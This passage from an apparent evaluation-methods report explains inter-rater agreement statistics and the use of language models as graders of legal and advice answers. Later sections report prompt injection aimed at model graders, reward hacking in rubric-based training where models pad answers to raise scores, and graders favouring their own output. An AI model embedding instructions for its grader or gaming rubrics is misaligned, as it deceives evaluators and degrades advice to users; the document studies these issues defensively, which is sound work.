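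Graders also need an "I can't tell" option. Without it, they will probably pass a confident answer and fail an unusual one. The evaluator can send the points they can't judge to a specialist, such as a housing lawyer for eviction advice or a tax adviser for tax advice. Another AI system can also look for errors, as long as a person checks each objection against a source. Practitioners may still know things that neither system does, such as how the local court treats tenants who arrive without papers.

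Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the grader has no statement to look up. If the grader has never heard of a grant that would clear the client's debt, an answer that leaves it out will look complete. A specialist can partly fix this by listing the available options before seeing any answers.

Planting faults in answers can show how many faults graders miss. Suppose a specialist puts one wrong deadline into each of 20 otherwise sound answers, and the graders catch 14 of them, or 70%. If the graders also find seven of the AI's own wrong deadlines, the AI probably made about ten. This estimate assumes that the AI's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, but they may well be harder to spot if the AI knows more than the graders.

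## Measuring whether graders agree

If one housing lawyer passes a reply to a tenant and another fails it, the grade depends on who marked it. Having two graders mark the same replies shows how often this happens. Summarising the results in one number requires care, because two graders who pass nearly every reply will usually agree even if they don't read them.

### Five measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of replies that get the same mark from both graders. Suppose two graders mark 100 replies as pass or fail. Both pass 60, both fail 20, and each fails 10 that the other passes, so they agree on 80%. But each grader fails 30 replies in total, so if they had assigned those marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

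Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. This means the graders achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Plain kappa treats ratings of 1 and 2 as just as serious a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales, such as the legal aid ratings, because it penalises wider gaps more. The penalty is usually the square of the gap, so it is 1 for a one-step gap and 4 for a two-step gap. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the graders' average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. If two reviewers give the same rating to 66 of 100 files, differ by one step on 30 and differ by two steps on 4, their average penalty is 0.46. If the average penalty expected by chance is 1.2, weighted kappa is about 0.62.

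Both kinds of kappa compare two graders. Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, but it allows any number of graders and works even if some graders skipped answers. Kappa and alpha are negative when graders disagree more than chance would predict.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is usually more useful, because it also shows how much an evaluator would gain by averaging several graders' scores. It splits the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) into real differences between answers, differences in graders' strictness, and everything else, such as one grader's dislike of a particular answer.

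ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover variance)

If these variances are 100, 25 and 75, the ICC is 0.50. Researchers call this version ICC(2,1), where the 1 means a single grader's score. *How Far Are We?* (2026), an evaluation of AI on mathematical modelling problems, uses it to judge whether scores would be similar with a different but comparable group of experts. ICC(2,k) describes the average of *k* graders and is normally higher, so readers need to know which version was used to interpret an ICC of 0.8.

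Another version of the ICC leaves out the variance between graders, which raises the value in this example to 0.57. The increase reflects how much of the disagreement comes from some graders being stricter than others. As *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) points out, calibration can correct a consistent bias, but poor agreement about which answers are better is a more serious problem.

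| Measure | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | With any marks, beside another measure | Looks high when nearly every answer passes |
| Kappa | Two graders, with pass or fail or other categories | Drops sharply when one category is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders, with an ordered scale | Depends on the choice of penalties |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several graders, or incomplete marking | Falls when the answers are all alike |
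| ICC | Numerical scores, and deciding how many graders to average | Falls when the answers are all alike |

### Double marking in Scotland

The Scottish civil legal aid scheme provides a rare published record of double marking in law. Its reviewers had marked 7,122 files by September 2006. In a preliminary check of the double-marked files, Sherr and Paterson found that reviewers gave the same overall score to two-thirds of them and agreed on pass or fail for over 85%.

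The second figure is less impressive when compared with chance. On average, reviewers failed 9.7% of files. Two reviewers who each failed that share at random would agree on 82% of files (0.903² + 0.097² = 0.825). If the true agreement was exactly 85%, kappa was (0.85 − 0.825) ÷ (1 − 0.825), or about 0.14. For 1,000 files, that would look like this:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
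|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 828 | 75 |
| First reviewer fails | 75 | 22 |

When one reviewer failed a file, the other would have failed it only 23% of the time.

This calculation assumes that double-marked files failed at the same rate as files in general. If the scheme double-marked more of the doubtful files and 20% of them failed, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.53. The 85% figure is also a lower bound on agreement. If reviewers agreed on 90% of files and failed 9.7%, kappa would be 0.43, and a second reviewer would confirm nearly half of the fails.

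Kappa also falls steeply with disagreement when failures are rare, because chance agreement is already high and leaves little room for improvement. At the Scottish fail rate, each extra percentage point of disagreement lowers kappa by almost 0.06, compared with 0.02 if half the files failed. The ICC can behave the same way. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 83% to 100% of the time on whether the follow-up was appropriate, yet the ICC was 0.33. This item belonged to a group of yes-or-no items, many of which were answered "yes" nearly every time.

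A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the marking was careless. But kappa's harshness is partly justified, because a pass mark is mainly meant to catch bad work, and agreement on hundreds of easy passes is weak evidence that graders can do that. Evaluators should publish all four counts, as in the table above, so readers can see how often graders agreed about failures.

The two-thirds figure needs the same caution. Because 9.7% of files failed and 10.3% got a distinction, about 80% must have received a middle score. Two reviewers would therefore give the same score by chance on roughly 66% of files. This is approximate because some reviewers used half marks. But unless the double-marked files varied more than the rest, reviewers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

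Reviewers graded more alike over the three-year cycle, during which they had feedback sessions every six months. After the first six months, 8 of 17 had a fail rate within 4 percentage points of the group's. By the end, 14 of 16 did. The number whose distinction rate was that close to the group's rose from 4 to 12.

Chance explains part of this change. If a reviewer marks 70 files in six months, chance typically moves their fail rate by 3.5 points, but over 419 files, the average for the whole cycle, it moves the rate by only 1.4 points. Still, if all 17 reviewers were equally strict, about 12 should have been within 4 points after 70 files, so the early differences were probably real. Reviewers with similar fail rates may also fail different files, just as two totals within MaPS's 5% tolerance can come from different marks.

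None of these measures shows why graders disagree. In the Scottish criminal pilot, the reasons emerged only from a detailed comparison of files that both reviewers had marked. The reviewers differed in how they treated things a file didn't mention, and one required only minimum adequate performance to pass while the other required something better. They settled on a shared pass mark, the competence of a solicitor of ordinary skill, which is Scotland's test for professional negligence. Sherr and Paterson report that the reviewers then marked more files with "a high degree of uniformity", but give no figure.

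Different pass marks can produce a low kappa even when graders agree completely about quality. Suppose two reviewers rank 20 files in the same order, but one fails the worst two and the other fails the worst eight. They agree on 70% of the files, and their kappa is 0.29. Choosing a single pass mark would remove this disagreement, but more training on what good work looks like would not help.

### Seventeen law professors

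Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, studied an essay question that 16 American law schools included in their contracts exams. Each school's professor sent in five answers, and every professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl puts the number of professors at 17 and notes that they had no scoring guide. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single professor's grades was 0.58, but the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

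Both figures describe the same grades. When graders mark independently, averaging preserves the real differences between answers and divides the rest of the variance by the number of graders. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses this, where *r* is the reliability of one grader and *k* is the number of graders:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For 17 professors, this is 17 × 0.58 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 ÷ 10.28 = 0.96. With two professors it would be 0.73, and with three it would be 0.81, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. If only one professor reads a student's exam, the grade has a reliability of 0.58, not 0.96.

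An average grade can be reliable and still reflect something other than the quality of the advice. The professors' average grades correlated 0.56 with answer length, more than with the students' scores on the law school admission test (0.45). Longer answers may have covered more law, but the grades also correlated 0.25 with handwriting quality. If most of the professors preferred neat writing, averaging their grades would preserve that preference.

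### A German exam marked 230 times

*Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"; Hufeld, 2024) reports a study in which 23 people marked students' answers to a mock administrative law exam at a Munich university. They gave 230 grades to 15 answers, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is the lowest pass. They had a model solution but no scheme showing how many points each step was worth. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart. One answer got a 4 from one marker and a 14 from another.

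Markers often disagreed about whether borderline answers should pass. Four answers averaged below the pass mark of 4, yet 44% of their individual grades were passes. Two others averaged between 4 and 5, and 35% of their grades were fails. In Bavaria's state exams, a third examiner steps in when the first two differ by three points or more. Hufeld estimates that only 42% of grades in the experiment would fall within one point of an answer's average.

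The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for three sets of five answers were 0.62, 0.86 and 0.50. The grades support a simpler explanation for the differences than Hufeld's suggestion that some answers were more controversial than others.

| Answers | Range of average grades | Typical standard deviation of the grades for one answer | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3.8 to 8.9 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
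| 6 to 10 | 3.0 to 14.1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 11 to 15 | 3.5 to 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

Markers disagreed about as much on answers 6 to 10 as on the first five. The ICC was higher for answers 6 to 10 because they varied more in quality, with one outstanding answer and two failing ones. Five answers are too few to estimate an ICC precisely, and the confidence interval for the last set runs from 0.23 to 0.90.

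Adding a few terrible answers to an AI evaluation will likewise raise the ICC without making anyone a better grader. It helps to also report the typical gap in points between graders' scores, which depends less directly on the mix of answers.

A points scheme seems to make markers agree more. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, report on another German mock exam and conclude that marking with such a scheme is more objective. According to Nagl, the spread of grades was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it. These figures come from two separate groups of markers, so some of the difference may be due to the markers rather than the scheme. A scheme can also increase agreement by denying credit to a good answer that the scheme's writer didn't expect.

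### When experts disagree on principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented questions about mental health. After a 90-minute calibration session, they rated eight qualities of each answer, such as correctness and empathy, from 1 to 5. They did not know which model had written each answer. The pooled intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of all three. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.40 as poor and values of 0.75 or above as excellent.

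Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of graders needed to reach a target reliability *R*:

*k* = *R* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*r* × (1 − *R*))

For a target of 0.80, this is 0.8 × 0.731 ÷ (0.269 × 0.2) = 10.9, so the evaluation would need 11 such psychiatrists.

Suicide, self-harm and hallucinations were among the subjects the psychiatrists disagreed about most. Their ratings were typically 0.60 points from the group's average when an answer risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about every subject. Disagreement matters more for suicide because someone could die if a dangerous answer is rated safe.

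The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the more lenient one gave a 4. The ICC for this quality was only 0.087, and alpha was −0.20.

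By this formula, it would take 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 on this quality. Their average would be stable, in that another 42 from the same population would probably get a similar one. But the average would depend on how many people in that population held each view. If two-thirds of them gave an answer a 4 and the rest gave it a 2, the average would be 3.3, even though nobody thought the answer deserved a 3. With the proportions reversed, it would be 2.7.

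The formula treats disagreement as error that cancels out. That is reasonable when a tired grader overlooks a sentence, but the two psychiatrists had read the same sentence and wanted different things from it. Averaging their ratings makes the result depend on how many graders hold each view, and hides the fact that they disagreed.

One debt adviser may fail any reply that explains bankruptcy without referring the person to an adviser, while another may think someone who can't get an appointment for a month needs the information now. Graders can separately record whether the reply explains bankruptcy correctly and whether it includes a referral, and they will probably agree on both. The evaluator can then publish two pass rates, such as 55% if a referral is required and 85% if it is optional, and let the organisation using the chatbot choose its policy openly.

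Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend having experts state their approach before they start, keeping each rating linked to that approach, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review. This is sensible, but a study of three psychiatrists can't show whether their approaches are common in the profession or peculiar to them. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so it is also unclear how consistent their own ratings would have been. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, but a rubric that specified whether answers needed an explicit reminder of AI's limits would surely have produced much closer marks on that point, even if nobody changed their mind about the policy.

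### Why some studies report higher agreement

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior experts rated reports by 16 AI models and 60 doctors. Reliabilities for the average of the five experts' ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single expert's reliability was between 0.37 and 0.76, so averaging explains part of the difference from 0.27.

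Averages make agreement look particularly strong when the panel is large. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated AI counselling, the ICC on four of the five outcomes was 0.20 to 0.26 for one expert and 0.79 to 0.84 for the average of 15 experts. But only eight to ten experts rated each transcript, and averaging nine ratings raises an ICC of 0.20 to 0.69 rather than 0.79.

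The reports on Chinese medicine also varied enormously in quality. One model gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis, which five experts can easily agree is bad. The reliability of the experts' ratings of the herbal ingredients was 0.91 for the AI reports but only 0.67 for the doctors' reports, which probably varied less. A debt charity choosing between three good systems should expect agreement closer to 0.67.

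*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) shows how alpha depends on how much the sessions vary in quality. In one set of counselling sessions, pairs of experts gave the same rating 47% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. In another, the figures were 42% and 94%. But alpha was 0.52 in the first set and 0.24 in the second, which had only six sessions, all of similar quality.

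Experts also agree more about facts than about style. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), three medical experts rated 59 answers to questions from pregnant women in India. Weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for how well the answer suited the local context, and 0.14 for communication. These figures are rough because not every expert rated every answer, and for local context, one pair of experts had both rated only eight answers.

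The experts' scores for communication were usually close, even though the kappa was low. On a three-point scale, an expert's score was within half a point of the others' average 72% of the time. Small, consistent differences over borderline answers can lower kappa a lot when the scale is this short. Jha and colleagues still consider tone and clarity inherently subjective, which seems right. In a case like this, the evaluator should report both the kappa and the typical gap between scores.

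The wording of the task may affect agreement most. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters reached a single-rater ICC of 0.82 on a subject as sensitive as any the psychiatrists rated. They identified the stage a model had reached in recognising a user's delusions, which is closer to describing an answer than to judging its quality. One rater still gave consistently higher scores than the others. For models that never got beyond the first stage, alpha was close to zero or negative, although the raters agreed on these models most.

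Legal studies also support the explanation that specific criteria help graders agree. Nagl lists a study of Thai bar exam essays in which alpha among three examiners was 0.36 overall, but 0.75 where the marking rules were explicit. In another study, attorneys who marked yes-or-no criteria for legal research reached a kappa of 0.64. Even when graders agree on the marks, someone still has to decide whether the criteria describe good advice.

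### How many graders and double-marked answers to use

The number of graders needed depends on how the scores will be used. If decisions are made about individual answers, such as whether to publish each one on a charity's website, each answer needs its own reliable score. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the number of graders needed per answer.

| ICC for one grader | Graders needed for 0.80 | Graders needed for 0.90 |
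|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.58 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 4 |

If only a system's average matters, it is better to have more graders in total than more graders per answer. With the variances from the earlier example (100 between answers, 25 between graders and 75 left over), two graders who each mark half of 300 answers give an average with a standard error of 3.6 points. Almost all of that error arises because those two people may be unusually strict or generous. The standard error is still 3.6 if both mark all 300 answers, but it falls to 2.2 if six graders split them. To compare two systems, every grader should mark answers from both, so that strictness affects both systems equally.

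An evaluator could plan the marking like this:

1. Decide whether the result will be a verdict on single answers, a system's average, a comparison between systems or a rate of serious failures.
2. Have at least three graders mark the same 40 or so answers alone. The answers should vary about as much as those in the real evaluation.
3. Calculate percentage agreement for each criterion and the ICC for the overall score. With three graders and 40 answers, an ICC of 0.50 could really be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, which would mean ten graders per answer or two. If the choice is expensive, mark more answers before making it.
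4. Read the disagreements before hiring more graders. If someone missed a sentence, more careful marking will help. If graders understood a criterion differently, rewrite it and test it on new answers. If they understand each other and still disagree, report the result under each standard.
5. Choose the number of graders. If the table asks for more than four per answer, improving the criteria is probably cheaper.
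6. Choose the number of double-marked answers. If graders agree on about 85%, then 50 double-marked answers estimate that figure to within about 10 percentage points and 200 to within 5.
7. Publish the agreement between the original marks, before any discussion, with its margin of error and the number of graders it describes.

When failures are rare, a random sample gives a less precise estimate of kappa. With a fail rate of 9.7% and 85% agreement, kappa from 100 double-marked answers could be wrong by about 0.26 in either direction, compared with 0.14 if half the answers failed. The evaluator can get a second mark for every answer that the first grader failed and for a random sample of the passes, instead of double-marking thousands of answers at random. The second grader must not know which answers the first grader failed.

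Suppose the first grader fails 97 of 1,000 answers. The second grader then grades all 97 failures and 150 of the 903 passes, 247 answers in all. Each of the 150 represents about six passes, so if the second grader fails 12 of them, the first grader probably passed about 72 answers that the second would have failed. The evaluator has to apply this weighting before calculating agreement or kappa, because the 247 answers contain a far higher share of failures than the full set.

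## Using a language model as the grader

Double marking 1,000 answers can take experts weeks, so most new tests of legal AI use a language model as the marker. Nagl reports that since 2025 the leading legal benchmarks have settled on one design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model checks the answers against it. This is fast and cheap, but model graders make mistakes that people don't, and some of those mistakes favour particular systems.

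### From one criterion to a total

A model grader usually works on one criterion at a time. For the tenant in Derby, the steps would be:

1. The evaluator's software sends the model the tenant's question, the answer and one criterion, such as "tells the tenant to attend the hearing".
2. The model returns a verdict (met, not met, not applicable or can't tell), the passage that supports it, and a short reason.
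3. The software checks that the passage really appears in the answer.
4. It does the same for every other criterion, then repeats the whole process, perhaps three times in all.
5. It takes the majority verdict on each criterion, applies the weights and adds up the points.

Ordinary code should add up the marks, because language models make mistakes in arithmetic. Marking 60 answers against ten criteria three times takes 1,800 requests if each request covers one criterion. Some evaluators save money by sending all the criteria in one request, but then the verdict on one criterion may influence the next.

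The quoted passage lets a person check a verdict in seconds. Code can confirm only that the passage appears in the answer, not that it supports the verdict. If the passage doesn't appear, the grader has made an error, and Nagl recommends repeating the request or asking a person, and never deducting points from the answer. A passage that does appear can still be quoted out of context. Suppose an answer says, "You may have heard that you must attend the hearing, but once you've paid there's no need." A grader could quote "you must attend the hearing" as proof that the answer gives this advice. An omission has no passage to quote, so a verdict of "not met" needs a reason instead.

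Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method for German tax law in *SteuerLLM*. They split the reference solutions to 115 exam questions into separate legal statements, worth 1,035.5 points in total, and had a second model decide how much credit each answer earned for each statement. Partial credit is normal in exams, but Nagl finds that graders agree more often on yes-or-no verdicts. Some of that extra agreement comes from discarding information, since a half-right statement has to count as right or wrong.

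### What Nagl's review of legal grading found

Nagl compared 19 studies in which software graded free-text legal answers. Models agreed most with human graders when the models had material written for the task. Without a sample solution or a rubric, open models' grades for German criminal law scripts had almost no relation to the human grades. The table gives some of the main figures for models that had such material. A kappa or ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, but a grader that is always too generous can still reach a correlation of 1.

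| What the model graded | Measure | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| German public law exam, with sample solution and marking scheme | Weighted kappa | 0.91 (0.58 with neither) | 0.91 |
| German criminal law exam, with the same material | Weighted kappa | 0.60 (0.31 with neither) | Not reported |
| Four US law school finals, with the professor's rubric | Correlation | 0.78 to 0.93 (0.66 to 0.80 without) | One question regraded |
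| German case solutions, with a reference solution and ten general criteria | Correlation; ICC for people | 0.76 with the average of three reviewers | 0.63 for a single reviewer |
| US legal research, yes-or-no criteria | Kappa | 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys | 0.64 between attorneys |
| Chinese legal practice tasks | Correlation | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.88, one expert with the average |
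| LexRubric | Kappa per criterion | 0.59 | Not reported |

The first row looks very good, but it seems to rest on only 16 scripts. The benefit of the sample solution and marking scheme also depends on the model. They helped GPT-5 but made its successor, GPT-5.1, agree less with the human graders.

The legal research study compared each model with a majority of three attorneys, but compared the attorneys only with each other. A majority or an average contains less random error than one person's marks, so it is easier to agree with. The study's figures therefore do not establish that models grade better than attorneys.

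For the German case solutions, if one reviewer's reliability is 0.63, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.84 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A fourth reviewer's expected correlation with that average is the square root of 0.63 × 0.84, or about 0.73. The model's correlation of 0.76 with the average is therefore roughly what another competent reviewer would achieve, which is a good result but much less striking than a direct comparison of 0.76 with 0.63 would suggest.

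Some studies did not compare the model's grades with people's. One Brazilian benchmark reports agreement of 0.98, but only between models. Another study checked its grader on three exam scripts, all of which had passed, so it could not show whether the grader would recognise a failing one.

Nagl's most worrying finding for open-ended advice is that nobody has tested whether these graders give proper credit to a defensible answer that takes a different approach from the rubric. There are hints that they may not. The model's grades for the German case solutions differed most from people's on presentation and on results that students had reached by different reasoning. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, three examiners interpreted an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's interpretation, and none matched the minority's, although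 it was also defensible. Similarly, a debt adviser who sensibly recommends insolvency could lose marks if the rubric's author expected a repayment plan.

### Lawyers and models with the same rubric

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gave lawyers and models the same rubrics. The dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean court judgments. A model turned each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, a family claimed on an insurance policy after a death. The main issue was whether the policy covered the death, which depended on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident.

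Systems read the facts of a case and predict the court's decision, with reasons. A correct final order earns 5 of the 10 points, raising the issues the court considered earns 2, and reaching the court's conclusions on those issues earns 3.

Two groups of licensed lawyers marked answers to 44 of these problems. The groups agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Alpha between the lawyers and the stronger models was 0.62 to 0.74, but it was only 0.20 for the smallest model in one open family. Half the points depend on the final order, which is either right or wrong, so agreement on the issues alone may be lower.

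When a model's grading differed from the lawyers', it was usually too lenient. The models seldom missed an issue that the answer had raised, but they often gave credit for a legal concept that was only similar to the one in the rubric. In some model families, the smaller models graded more strictly and agreed more closely with the lawyers than the larger ones.

Similar concepts can differ in ways that matter to a client. In England and Wales, "breathing space" is a legal scheme that pauses most interest and enforcement for 60 days, while a lender may refuse a payment holiday. A grader that treats the two as the same would credit a reply that suggests only a payment holiday for legal protection it never mentioned.

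Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that model graders were similarly lenient in medicine and science. They collected 53,447 cases in which a model grader marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all marked it as unmet, and used a model to sort the cases by cause. The examples below apply these causes to advice.

| Cause | Share | Example |
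|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36% | The criterion requires the hearing and proof of income, and the reply mentions only the hearing |
| The grader infers something that the answer never states | 35% | "The judge will decide on the day" counts as telling the tenant to attend |
| The answer matches the topic or a related idea, but not the precise point | 29% | A payment holiday counts as breathing space |

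The weaker of the two graders made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, with each kind making up almost the same share of the total. A better model therefore makes fewer errors, but of the same kinds. Better criteria also help. Testing one thing at a time removes most errors of the first kind, and errors of the third kind become less likely if the criterion explicitly rules out the near miss, as in "a payment holiday does not count".

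### Length, drift and instructions in the answer

Model graders tend to favour long answers, beyond the credit those answers earn by covering more criteria. An evaluator can test for this by padding a reply with sentences that add nothing and grading it again. If the score rises, the grader is rewarding length.

A model can also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. Suppose it gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, at random. With ten criteria, 40% of answers would contain at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Taking the majority verdict of three runs on each criterion reduces this to about 7%. Repetition doesn't correct consistent mistakes, such as always confusing breathing space with a payment holiday.

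Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) were concerned that general models' scores depend on an answer's length and on how the evaluator words the instructions. In *Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation*, they therefore trained a model specifically to grade answers to 2,000 open-ended finance questions against rubrics. A dedicated grader may well be more consistent, but it can still make systematic errors, so it needs the same checks as a general model.

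An answer may contain instructions for how to grade it, and models sometimes follow them. Nagl cites a study in which such attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average across several rubric-based graders. A developer could insert these instructions deliberately, or a chatbot that searches the web might copy them from a page by accident. Evaluators should keep the answer clearly separate from the grader's own instructions, test the grader with known manipulation attempts, and have a person read any answer that addresses the grader.

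### Preferring its own work

Model graders tend to favour their own output. In a comparison of chatbots with lawyers or debt advisers, a model grader might rank the chatbot first when a practitioner would not, or pass work that isn't good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model marking its own attempts at such tasks could well be more generous than Epoch was.

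Precise criteria do not remove a model's bias towards its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, so the right verdict was certain. When an answer failed a criterion, a model could be over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the model had written it. On HealthBench, where the criteria need more judgement, self-preference changed systems' scores by up to 10 points, enough to reverse the order of two good systems.

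Hiding who wrote each answer does little to reduce a model's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked the same answer. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. Models also favoured answers by other models from the same family. The models probably favour a familiar style, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting all the answers in one style reduced the bias.

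In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models that revised text to meet checkable rules, and found little or no sign of the bias. But judging advice is a different task from revising text to meet a rule, and the two studies of medical answers are closer to it.

The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a company whose systems are not in the test. If the test covers every major developer, the evaluator can use several graders and compare any two systems using only the graders related to neither. Averages that leave out only each system's own related graders are not comparable, because each system is then scored by a different set of graders and some graders are stricter than others. Comparing AI systems with human advisers requires human graders.

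### Training a system against its rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, the system writes several answers to a question, a model grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of questions, the system learns to write whatever scores well, which may not be good advice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the difference in medical advice. The researchers trained a small open model against rubrics whose points a grader simply added up. They then scored the model on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question and on a separate set of physicians' criteria, not used in training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for that particular person.

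| | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria | 26.6 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| Physicians' separate criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would report an improvement. But the trained model's answers were four times as long, and the important advice was often hard to find. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to get medical help.

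The researchers attribute this to some criteria being easier to meet than others. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance, and it is far easier to produce. They tested this explanation by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

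Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the lost quality, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the criteria helped more. A group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Even then, the trained model did worse on the physicians' criteria than it had before training.

A model did all the scoring in this study, and the systems were small. The result also varied by subject. In writing and general conversation, model judges given no rubric preferred the trained version. But the medical result fits the worry about advice. A system trained on a long housing checklist could learn to mention deposits, repairs and budgeting in every reply, and not mention the hearing until the last paragraph.

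A better grader solves part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model against a weak grader and another against a strong one, and checked both with three frontier models. The share of newly earned medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Even after training with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubric mostly rewarded completeness.

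Training can also improve one part of the advice at the expense of another. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on LEGIT's scores, it reached more correct conclusions but raised fewer of the issues. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found the same pattern within other rubrics, where scores in some categories fell while the total rose. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for each category.

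*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when a system is learning to raise its grader's scores without giving better answers. At regular intervals, the training grader and a stronger one from another company score the same answers to questions the system has not seen. If one grader always scores five points higher, the gap stays the same, so a widening gap suggests the training is the cause. But two graders using the same rubric will both miss whatever it leaves out, so practitioners also need to read some answers without it. The evaluator should also keep the test's own criteria from developers.

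### Panels of models

Several models can grade the same answer. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) used a panel of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 to grade oral exams at New York University. The exams were taken by 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Each model scored the transcript from 0 to 4 on five qualities. It then read the other two models' scores and reasons, with the models' names removed, and could revise its own scores. The grading cost less than a dollar per exam.

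| | Autumn: before and after deliberation | Spring: before and after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| All three gave the same score | 29%, then 74% | 49%, then 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52, then 0.86 | 0.65, then 0.90 |
| Gemini's average above Claude's, out of 20 | 3.3 points, then 1.1 | 2.0 points, then 0.4 |

Deliberation greatly increased agreement but did not remove Gemini's leniency. Ipeirotis and Rizakos believe that the models changed their scores in response to evidence, because the models cited passages from the transcript when they did so, but accept that the scores may have moved closer together through conformity.

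None of these figures compares the panel with a human examiner. If all three models overlook the same weakness, they can agree perfectly on the wrong grade. A better test, as with the physicians who discussed records in pairs, would be to have two panels deliberate separately on the same transcripts and see whether their grades move closer together.

How much a panel improves accuracy depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models wrongly passes 10% of the replies that ignore a hearing. If their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly passes only 2.8% of those replies. If all three make errors on the same replies, the panel still wrongly passes 10%, by unanimous vote.

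The evidence suggests that models' errors overlap. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kinds of error in weak and strong graders, and most of the models in the Thai study sided with the same examiners. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The overlap is unsurprising because different companies' models learn from much of the same text.

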